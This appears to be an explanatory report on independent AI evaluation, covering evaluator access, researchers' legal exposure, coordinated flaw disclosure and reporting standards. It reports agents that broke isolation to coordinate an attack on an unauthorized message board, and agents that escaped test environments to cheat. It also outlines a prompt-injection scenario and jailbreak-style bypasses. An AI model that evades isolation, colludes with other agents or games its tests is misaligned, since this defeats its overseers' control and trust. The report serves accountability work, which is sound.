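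METR spent six days at OpenAI without payment and published its findings on 26 August, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

The investigation covered only what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, although some of their activity fell outside those dates. METR also couldn't question the model that was mainly involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR's findings are therefore stronger on what the agents did that week than on why they did it or whether they would do it again. OpenAI had planned for only two days of work on site, but it invited the investigators back twice when they needed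 more data.

Anthropic had reported incidents of its own, in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September Anthropic promised an institute that had reviewed the OpenAI incidents "wide-ranging access". On 5 December, METR's home page featured its investigation at OpenAI but no equivalent report on Anthropic's incidents.

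### Why companies want control

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious users, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of the company's computing and training. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators this material and let them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Deeper access also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can read a model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and that a version without safeguards could help a criminal. An evaluator that works for several companies might also accidentally pass technical knowledge between them.

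Evaluators also face attacks. METR's *Updates* records two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

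Companies can deal with many of these risks without reducing evaluators' access. They can let an evaluator use the model through a controlled connection, so that the weights never leave the company's computers, or have the evaluator read documents on site. The double-blind pilot at Google also hid the evaluator's questions from the company. These methods prevent theft, but they don't settle how much the evaluator should publish.

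Company review before publication can also improve accuracy, because the company may notice that an evaluator used the wrong settings or misread an internal document. This is a good reason to let the company comment but a weak reason to give it a veto, because if the two still disagree, the evaluator can publish its finding and the company can publish its objection.

Anthropic's reason for its redactions in November is harder to assess. Publishing information that speeds up other developers could increase the risks from AI, but withholding it also protects Anthropic's position in the market. METR saw the redacted material, but the public has only METR's description of it. An official or a second evaluator with the same access could judge whether each redaction was necessary.

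### The terms that evaluators want

Some evaluators have tried to standardize these agreements so they don't have to negotiate each one from scratch. AEF-1, a 2025 standard, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the property they are testing. Where relevant, they should also receive the hidden instructions the developer gives the model, information about its training, earlier internal test results and known weaknesses. They should be able to fine-tune the model if customers can. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard.

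In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published more ambitious terms in its open letter, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
- Each company works with several evaluators with different expertise, who can tell the public where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
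- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies do not retaliate with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

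Anthropic's recent arrangements meet some of these conditions. It has announced "employee-like" access for METR and lets METR publish its own conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Its redactions in November are harder to judge, because the letter allows companies to protect critical interests in intellectual property, and a company could describe almost any useful research result that way. The letter also calls for a "time-limited" redaction process, which would stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely but does not clearly require it to release the hidden evidence later.

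Many of the signatories lead or work for evaluation groups, which would gain work and influence if companies accepted the terms. Others are academics with less to gain, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories warn in the letter that evaluators inside companies should add to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not replace them.

### Money and dependence

An evaluator that depends on fees from developers has a reason to please them. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its outside evaluators for their time. Payment doesn't make a finding false, and small groups may be unable to afford unpaid work, but readers should know about it. Payment is more worrying when the company also writes the report, as Google did, because the evaluator then has less opportunity to correct a flattering account.

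METR takes no fees but accepts free use of models, which it valued at about $400,000 for the investigation at OpenAI. It raised roughly $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could have paid for the model use itself. The free use alone is therefore unlikely to have bought a favourable report.

Access is a more serious form of dependence, because money can't replace it. METR lists 15 evaluations of models since 2023. It did 12 in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and METR did them without any company's involvement. METR could test every released American model as an ordinary customer, but then it couldn't examine models before release or see private evidence. Evaluators and developers can both understand this without any threat from the developer.

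METR's harsh review in May is evidence that it doesn't always soften its findings, and Anthropic later gave it more access. But one case can't show what happens to less prominent evaluators. If a company quietly stops inviting a small group after a critical report, the decision may look like an ordinary change of supplier. This is why the letter calls for protected funding as well as a ban on retaliation.

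Staff moves between developers and evaluators also create conflicts of interest, because a former employee may still hold shares in the developer or hope to return. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. The letter has a similar general rule, but its specific minimum conditions cover ownership, business ties and payment, not job offers. California's new law does bar registered auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they audit it.

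Using several evaluators reduces dependence on any one of them, but only if they are independent. Under the letter's terms, Accenture, a large consulting firm with many kinds of clients, would qualify as Anthropic's evaluator only if the two had no other significant business together.

### When the developer says no

A developer can avoid an invited evaluation by not inviting the evaluator. In September 2026 Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release evaluations of its models. Semafor described fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced AI.

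Oral (2026) reports in *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* that Anthropic had limited the model for the time being to selected American organizations. That restriction would exclude a British institute, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made no exception for government safety testers who had examined its earlier models. In the same week, Anthropic promised wide access to the institute that had investigated OpenAI, which suggests that the company was not withdrawing from outside scrutiny in general.

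A possible explanation emerged on 25 September, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month. The White House's request explains the second refusal better than the first, because news of it came more than two weeks after the first refusal.

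The interruption seems to have been short. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its pre-release access to new models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By 1 December the institute had published its results for two OpenAI models that it had tested without their cyber safeguards, access that an ordinary customer would not have had.

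Because AISI was publicly funded, it did not need fees from Anthropic or OpenAI. It still depended on them for access to their models, and a foreign government could ask the companies to delay that access.

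## May researchers test a system without permission, and how should they disclose flaws?

A developer can refuse to invite an evaluator, but anyone with an ordinary account can test its released products. US law neither gives researchers a general right to do this nor generally forbids it. A company's terms of service may ban particular tests, and the best-documented penalty for breaking them is losing the account. Researchers also fear lawsuits and prosecution, but there are few examples in AI. A researcher who finds a flaw should normally tell the developer before the public, unless the flaw is already hurting people who could avoid the harm if warned.

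### Losing the account

A researcher who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, to test whether it will answer, may be breaking the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many common testing methods, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The terms also let companies close an account without explanation or appeal, or sue its owner.

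The researchers knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

Nobody knows how common such suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues relied on their own experience and informal talks with others in the field, and acknowledged that this left out people whom the rules had deterred from starting. They observed that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The risk of suspension can still affect which flaws people study, because a researcher who needs an account for other work may choose a milder test.

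### Computer-misuse law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to a computer without authorization or beyond what the user's authorization allows. It provides for prosecution and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not exceed their authorized access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling makes it harder to treat every breach of a usage policy as hacking, but the court left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of access.

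In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research, meaning tests done solely to find or fix a security flaw and designed to avoid harm. This definition covers someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing a stranger's messages and then reports the problem, but it may not cover someone who counts the chatbot's racist answers, because racism is not a security flaw. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, said the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The policy also doesn't prevent companies from suing.

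The legal actions against researchers that Longpre and colleagues describe come from computer security and social media. Their closest example from AI is a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI. In its defence, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to produce evidence.

Some tests can be crimes regardless of the researcher's motive. In some places it is illegal to knowingly generate sexual images of children, even to check whether a system's safeguards work. A company cannot waive criminal law, so its permission would not protect the tester.

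### The copyright exemption that researchers didn't get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers worried that an AI system's login or safety filter might count as such a lock. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing AI output.

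According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), opponents called the request too broad, premature and unclear about which locks researchers needed to bypass. The NTIA, which advises on the exemptions, supported a version modelled on the existing exemption for security research. It thought Section 1201 did not apply to most of the planned tests but might apply to certain prompts.

The Librarian refused the exemption. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law. An exemption from Section 1201 would not require a company to reopen a researcher's account after closing it.

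The refusal still helped researchers. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three methods that the Copyright Office said do not violate Section 1201 by themselves:

- using prompts to get around a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how many requests a user may send in a given time

The advocates who wrote the Center for Cybersecurity Policy post had asked for this clarification, but they acknowledge its limits. Breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal, and a method that doesn't breach Section 1201 can still breach a contract or computer-misuse law. Without a formal exemption, a researcher could cite the Copyright Office's view in court but couldn't be certain that a judge would agree.

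In the next round, now under way, supporters of new exemptions must submit their first evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents have until 22 February 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The office intends to recommend keeping every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider.

### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

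The best-known American test of whether a company can use its terms of service to punish published research is the lawsuit that the social media company X filed in July 2023 against CCDH, the non-profit that later estimated how many sexualized images Grok had made. X objected to CCDH's reports on hate speech, for which the non-profit had scraped posts from the site (collected them automatically with software). X's terms prohibit scraping, and the company claimed that the research had cost it millions of dollars in lost advertising.

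CCDH's supporters saw the contract claim as a way to punish criticism. The Knight Institute and three civil-liberties groups argued in a brief that companies should not be able to use such a claim to recover money for damage to their reputation, according to the institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. X's lawyer replied in court that the case was about security as well as advertising, and that CCDH could not decide for everyone when a good cause justified scraping. Judge Charles Breyer pointed out that X had not mentioned security when it estimated its losses, according to Courthouse News. X also had to show that CCDH could have foreseen those losses when it agreed to the terms.

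Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", according to Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. He applied a California law that lets courts quickly dismiss lawsuits that target statements on matters of public interest, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. X appealed. The appeal court heard arguments on 30 September 2026 and has not yet ruled, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*.

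The dismissal is encouraging for researchers whose findings drive away a company's customers, but it does not establish that they may ignore terms of service. X may still win on appeal. A company could also bring a narrower claim, such as one for the cost of repairing a service that a researcher's software had overloaded. In a separate case against Bright Data, which sells scraping tools, another judge dismissed X's contract claim and wrote that using such tools "is not inherently fraudulent", according to Courthouse News.

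Researchers may also face lawsuits in other countries. X sued Media Matters, an American watchdog group, in Ireland over an allegedly defamatory article. In December 2025 an American appeals court lifted an order that had blocked the Irish case, because Media Matters had waited too long to request the order (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

Lawsuits can discourage research even when the company loses. CCDH has been defending itself for more than three years. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Musk would sue them.

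### Would a safe harbour protect abusers?

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue over research that follows its published disclosure rules, and would waive any terms that forbid such research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, let them appeal suspensions, and restore accounts suspended by mistake. Researchers in turn would report flaws promptly and avoid harming users or accessing other people's data.

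Protection would depend on what people did, so criminals could not get it just by claiming to be researchers. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam messages and sends them to pensioners has harmed people and reported nothing, so the promise would not cover him. The company could still sue him, and the police could still arrest him.

This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court looks at the evidence afterwards, but it is less convincing for account suspensions. A company that sees an account asking for 200 recipes for nerve gas has to decide immediately whether to block it, and a chemist testing the safeguards may then look just like a terrorist. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each institution would use traceable access keys and answer for any misuse. That would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers.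 However, testers without an institution might struggle to get approval, and companies could still leave their harshest critics off the list of partners.

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company with that power could withdraw its protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it, so Longpre and colleagues want someone independent to decide. They do the kind of research that would benefit from their proposal, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting them more than the companies.

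### Which companies offer protection?

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers and found that only Cohere fully met their criterion for a legal safe harbour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta partly met it. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Meta protected only security research.

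In January 2026 HackerOne launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorized research, and to support researchers if others sue them over it. They can advertise this on their HackerOne profiles. Johnson found that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control, and that OpenAI vetted applicants for its own network of outside testers. Anthropic's policy covered people only if they tested its systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability, did no more than they needed to prove it, and coordinated with the company before publishing.

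A policy that protects "security research" may not cover a study of bias or bad medical advice, so researchers need to check which subjects and methods it allows.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills, four of them already law, in seven states and found that none created an offence for security researchers or gave them a safe harbour. The group is concerned that the bills could hinder research indirectly, because developers that must guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks may refuse to help people who are testing a network with its owner's permission. Connecticut reduces this problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorized access, so a permitted test doesn't count as one.

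### Can European researchers demand data?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data from very large platforms and search engines, which must also undergo audits under the Act. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, such as threats to elections or children.

Researchers can ask a company directly for information that is already public on its service, such as posts and how many people viewed them. Universities and non-profit groups can both do this if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. For data that is not public, researchers must belong to a research organization, apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is based and promise to publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade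 secrets.

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. It covers images that Grok posts publicly on X because X is a designated platform. A separate chatbot would need its own designation. A chatbot that searches the web has a stronger case for counting as a search engine than one that only holds private conversations.

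Even where Article 40 applies, it gives researchers a right to receive data, not to test a system, so it doesn't stop a company from suspending someone who jailbreaks its chatbot.

### Disclosing a flaw, step by step

Software researchers have spent about 30 years developing coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to fix the problem. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes an equivalent for AI that would also cover flaws other than security holes. Actual practice in AI has been looser. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop that his process for AI flaws amounted to writing a paper and posting it online, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

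Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden sentence on a web page can make an AI shopping assistant send its user's home address to a stranger.

To record the flaw, the researcher writes down the sentence she used, the date, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. She also records the model, its version, its settings and whether she used the company's website or another firm's app. Developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* said they need such details to fix a flaw, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. The report should also state whether the flaw has already harmed anyone. She should test with her own address. If a stranger's data appears, she should stop, report it and delete her copies.

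Researchers should identify everyone a flaw affects. A sentence that exposes a flaw in one assistant may also work on its rivals, because developers train their models in similar ways. One model may also run inside hundreds of other companies' products. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so telling one company may leave users of the others exposed.

*Building Trust* (2024) recommends first reporting a flaw confidentially to the model's provider. If the provider does not accept that the problem is a security flaw, the researcher can ask the CVE Program, which keeps a public list of software vulnerabilities, to assign the problem a number. When many companies are involved, a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center can help.

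The *FLARE-AI* team compared 12 reporting channels. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms varied widely:

| Channel | Whose systems | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9 to 20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Anyone's | 13 | 23 to 29 | Yes |
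| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone's | 15 | 53 | No |

A researcher who finds a flaw affecting four companies may have to fill in four different forms. The team therefore built a tool that takes one report, with six required fields, and can send it to every recipient the researcher selects. It does not accept reports about sexual images of children, because sending the evidence may be illegal, and directs people to the proper authorities instead. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws, but there is no evidence yet that the tool gets flaws fixed faster. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies and agencies could also subscribe to reports about particular models or kinds of harm.

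Researchers usually wait 90 days after reporting a flaw before publishing it. A researcher should propose the same publication date to everyone affected, because if one company announces its fix early, attackers may exploit the same flaw in the others' systems. She should also include that date in her report. Recipients said in *FLARE-AI* that they need it to decide which reports are urgent, but only CERT's and Google's forms asked for it.

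On the agreed date, the researcher publishes what she found, which products it affected, who has fixed it and what users should do. A company that disagrees can publish its own reply. An ordinary disclosure policy gives the company a say over timing but no right to redact her conclusions, though some invited evaluators accept such a right.

### When should a researcher wait?

The reasons for delaying publication are strong in the case of the shopping assistant. Attackers could copy the sentence within minutes, while users could not repair the assistant themselves. If the companies need 20 days to block the attack, immediate publication would give any criminal 20 days to use it. Waiting leaves users exposed only to criminals who have already found it.

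If criminals are already using the trick, secrecy protects fewer people. The researcher could immediately warn users to switch off web browsing, which would let them avoid the attack, and keep the hidden sentence to herself until the companies had blocked it.

A deadline also prevents a company from delaying forever. Deadlines are harder to apply to AI flaws, because developers often can't fix them as cleanly as a line of code. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) warns that weaknesses such as jailbreaks may persist despite extensive testing, and that publishing them could do harm. If the companies still have no fix after 90 days, the researcher could agree to a short extension in return for evidence of progress. After that, users should at least learn that the risk exists, even if she withholds the sentence.

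Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells parents to give young children ten times the correct dose of a painkiller. If 50 parents a day receive this advice, a 90-day delay in publication would expose 4,500 families. Publishing the flaw would barely help attackers, and parents could protect themselves immediately by following the label or calling a pharmacist.

The researcher should therefore contact the pharmacy and warn the public on the same day. She should first repeat the test and have a pharmacist confirm that the dose is wrong, because a false alarm could turn parents away from good advice. If the pharmacy switches off the chatbot during these checks, which may take a few hours, she should still publish, because parents who already received the advice need to know it was wrong.

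## What must a published evaluation report contain to be usable?

A published evaluation report must identify the system tested and give enough detail for readers to repeat the test, or at least check it. It must also let them judge whether the evaluator had a reason to prefer a particular result, and how far the conclusion applies beyond the test. Without this information, nobody else can safely rely on the report, even if it is correct. For example, a warning about a pharmacy's chatbot helps parents only if they can tell which chatbot it concerns, and the pharmacy can fix the fault only if it can reproduce the wrong answer.

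### Four sets of requirements

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the evaluator's circumstances. It proposes a checklist, called an audit card, that evaluators can add to an existing report. The card covers who did the work, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the results. One reason to include these details is "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for a lenient auditor. Readers can't spot this unless the report explains how the company and the auditor came to work together. The card should also state what would make the results out of date, such as further training of the model.

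*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Most of its 28 criteria concern the strength of the evidence. For example, a report should state what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluators chose that threshold before the test. If they chose it afterwards, they could have set it just above the model's score. In the standard's sample text, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score means only that the model needs more testing.

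The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* is mainly a guide to running automated tests, but much of it concerns records. Evaluators should record the model version, hosting company and settings, and keep the code and a full log of questions and answers. The log can show that a model misread its instructions or found the answers online, which an average score can hide. Evaluators should also refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. Otherwise the score partly reflects how well they fitted the prompts to the test.

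The Canadian AI Safety Institute's principles are broader. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), lists five minimum contents: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. Under these principles, evaluators should publish as much as they safely can, with more detail for riskier systems.

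| Detail | Audit Cards | STREAM | International network | Canadian principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on or off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Attempts per question | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Checks on the grader | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical uncertainty | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator's access and time | Yes | Partly | No | No |
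| Conflicts of interest | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| When the result expires | Yes | No | No | No |

An evaluator could follow the network's guide and describe a test very well without disclosing that the developer had paid for it. The audit card covers payments, but a report that followed only the card might not let readers tell whether the grader worked. Staufer and colleagues deliberately leave such details to guides on particular kinds of test.

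The two most technical documents also have narrow scopes. STREAM's first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and the network's guide excludes tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The guide also leaves out the interpretation of results. The American draft it builds on covers this in its last stage, analysing and reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

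More reporting leaves less time for testing, which is a problem for small groups. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. They also provide a three-page template. The network's members favoured templates but had not agreed on how flexible they should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. ISED warns that rigid templates could encourage evaluators to game them.

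STREAM grades only the reporting, so a model report could meet every applicable criterion while describing a benchmark with bad questions. But an expert could then tell from the report that the questions were bad.

### What existing reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 against their checklist. A report got 2 points for covering an item thoroughly, 1 for a minimal mention and 0 for omitting it. The average across all items was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They did much worse on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which includes payment, contracts and conflicts of interest. None stated what would make its results obsolete.

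Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and the British and American government institutes). In the study's table, these reports average just under 1 point, compared with about 0.8 for developers' reports. But none of the seven scored any points on integrity. The three reports that did were from developers, and they mostly disclosed the terms for people whose test results were compared with the model's, not for those who ran the evaluation.

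The study scored only what was in each report, so a zero doesn't mean that the evaluator was hiding something. METR, for example, describes its funding on its website. Readers often see a report without visiting the evaluator's website, so scoring the report alone is a reasonable test of the document, though not of the organization. The sample also predates METR's later reviews of Anthropic, which disclose whether the company could veto or redact them.

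Most of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined did not call for these disclosures. Eight called for reports to cover the integrity of the process, and only two called for them to describe the evaluator's access and resources.

### Making "12%" mean something

Suppose that an evaluator announces that an imaginary chatbot, Kestrel, "complied with 12% of dangerous requests". A usable report would add these details:

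| Detail | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Kestrel 2.1, tested 2–6 March 2026 |
| Safeguards | All on, as for ordinary customers |
| Requests | 200, written by the evaluator's staff: 120 about fraud and 80 about weapons |
| Attempts | One per request |
| Grader | An AI model, which marked 24 answers as compliant: 22 about fraud and 2 about weapons |
| Grader's errors | In a separate check against experts, it caught 90 of 100 compliant answers and wrongly marked 10 of 200 refusals |
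| Uncertainty | Estimated true rate of 8%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 14% |
| Access | An ordinary paid account; the company saw the report a week early but could not change it |
| Funding | A charity's grant, with no money from AI companies |
| Withheld | The weapons requests and all compliant answers; a government institute has copies |

If the company replaced Kestrel 2.1 in April, the result describes a product that customers may no longer be able to use.

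The report must also list which safeguards were on during the test. A result of 12% with the filters on describes what customers could get, while the same result with them off describes what a criminal might get by finding a way around them. Two evaluators could report 12% and 40% for the same model and both be right if only one of them tested with the filters on.

The headline figure also depends on the mix of requests. The grader marked 18% of the answers about fraud as compliant, but only 2.5% of those about weapons. If the staff had written 40 fraud requests and 160 weapons requests, the same behaviour would have produced a headline figure of about 6%. The figure also depends on where the requests came from. If the staff had kept only requests that an earlier version of Kestrel had answered, the figure would probably overstate how often Kestrel complies with dangerous requests in general.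 If they had taken the requests from a public benchmark, the developer might have trained Kestrel to refuse those exact questions, which would make the figure too low.

The grader's false alarms inflate the figure, as they can when software sorts social media posts, and the same correction applies:

- estimated true rate = (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.2%

The range of 2% to 14% allows for the small number of requests and the small samples used to estimate the grader's error rates. If a rival chatbot scored 10% on the same test, these figures would not show which was safer. The two weapons answers are especially doubtful. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of refusals would flag about four of 80, so both could be false alarms. An expert should read them before the evaluator tells anyone that Kestrel helps people build weapons.

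The number of attempts can change the result even more, because a criminal who gets a refusal can ask again. Suppose that every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success:

- chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − 0.88^10 = 72%

If the evaluator had instead made ten attempts at each request, and counted any success as compliance, a result of 12% would imply that a single attempt worked about 1.3% of the time. Real requests vary more than this calculation assumes. Some will succeed almost every time and others never, so evaluators should repeat the requests instead of relying on the calculation.

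The access terms and the funding affect which results reach the public, though they don't change the calculations. If Kestrel's maker could have vetoed the report, readers should wonder whether it had blocked a worse one. If a rival company had paid for the test, they should look more closely at how the staff chose the requests. Testing through an ordinary account instead of special access also gives the company less opportunity to provide the evaluator with a safer version than its customers use.

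Few readers will study all ten rows. UK AISI reports that the network's members agree that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The evaluator could therefore begin: "In March 2026, with its safeguards on, Kestrel 2.1 helped with an estimated 8% of our 200 test requests. The true figure is probably between 2% and 14%, and nearly all the answers our grader flagged were about fraud." The 8% applies only to requests like these, because the evaluator doesn't know what criminals ask.

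### Withholding hazardous details

Kestrel's evaluator can't publish everything, because a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make nerve gas would help a terrorist. ISED recommends deciding what to share with each of three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

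For the public version, evaluators can describe how they wrote and checked the questions, and invent harmless examples that resemble them. They can also print a real question with the dangerous parts blacked out. A sample from McCaslin and colleagues shows that a question demands a step-by-step laboratory procedure and is of about average difficulty for the test, but not which germ it concerns. An example also helps readers judge what the evaluator counts as compliance. If the grading rules were loose, a working recipe and a vague encyclopedia paragraph would both raise the compliance rate.

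Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement about them. In the Kestrel case, the evaluator could send the institute the 80 weapons requests, the answers and the grading rules. The institute's experts could regrade all 80 answers and put 20 randomly chosen requests to Kestrel themselves. They would then publish what they had received, what they had checked and where they disagreed with the evaluator. This would be much better evidence than a statement that the institute had "received the full data", which could be true even if nobody there had examined it.

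Readers would still have to trust someone. A second evaluator makes honest mistakes easier to catch and deception harder, but it may rely on the same developer for access or the same charity for funding. A government institute may want its own country's companies to look good. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers may struggle to verify evaluators' disclosures, and note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action.

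Evaluators can reduce how much readers must take on trust. Kestrel's evaluator could publish the grading rules, the totals for each subject and any of the 120 fraud requests that would not help a fraudster. Outsiders could then repeat much of the test. If their results matched the evaluator's, they would have some reason, though not proof, to believe the weapons results too. The evaluator could also choose a checker with different funders, or one in another country.

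STREAM's exception lets developers withhold proprietary methods as well as weapons-related details, so a company could use it to protect the public or its own market position. A report should therefore state why each important detail is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR disclosed much of this when Anthropic redacted its evidence on the pace of AI research, so readers at least knew how much they could not check.

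Evaluators may also keep harmless questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. ISED argues that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk of such training only by withholding a large share of their questions. To let outsiders judge the quality of the hidden questions, evaluators could publish a small random sample first and the rest when they retire the test. This would not help a customer choosing a model today, but researchers could later check whether the evaluator was credible.

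### Collecting results in one place

Even good reports are hard to compare if each evaluator records the details differently. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, is trying to put evaluation results into one format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. These results covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and originally came in 31 formats.

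Each record in the database has fields for the model, the settings, the scoring method and the source. A label shows whether the model's developer, an independent party or the people who contributed the record ran the test. If two sources disagree, the database keeps both results. For instance, Meta's LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test of academic knowledge because the evaluators used different software. A reader who found only one score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

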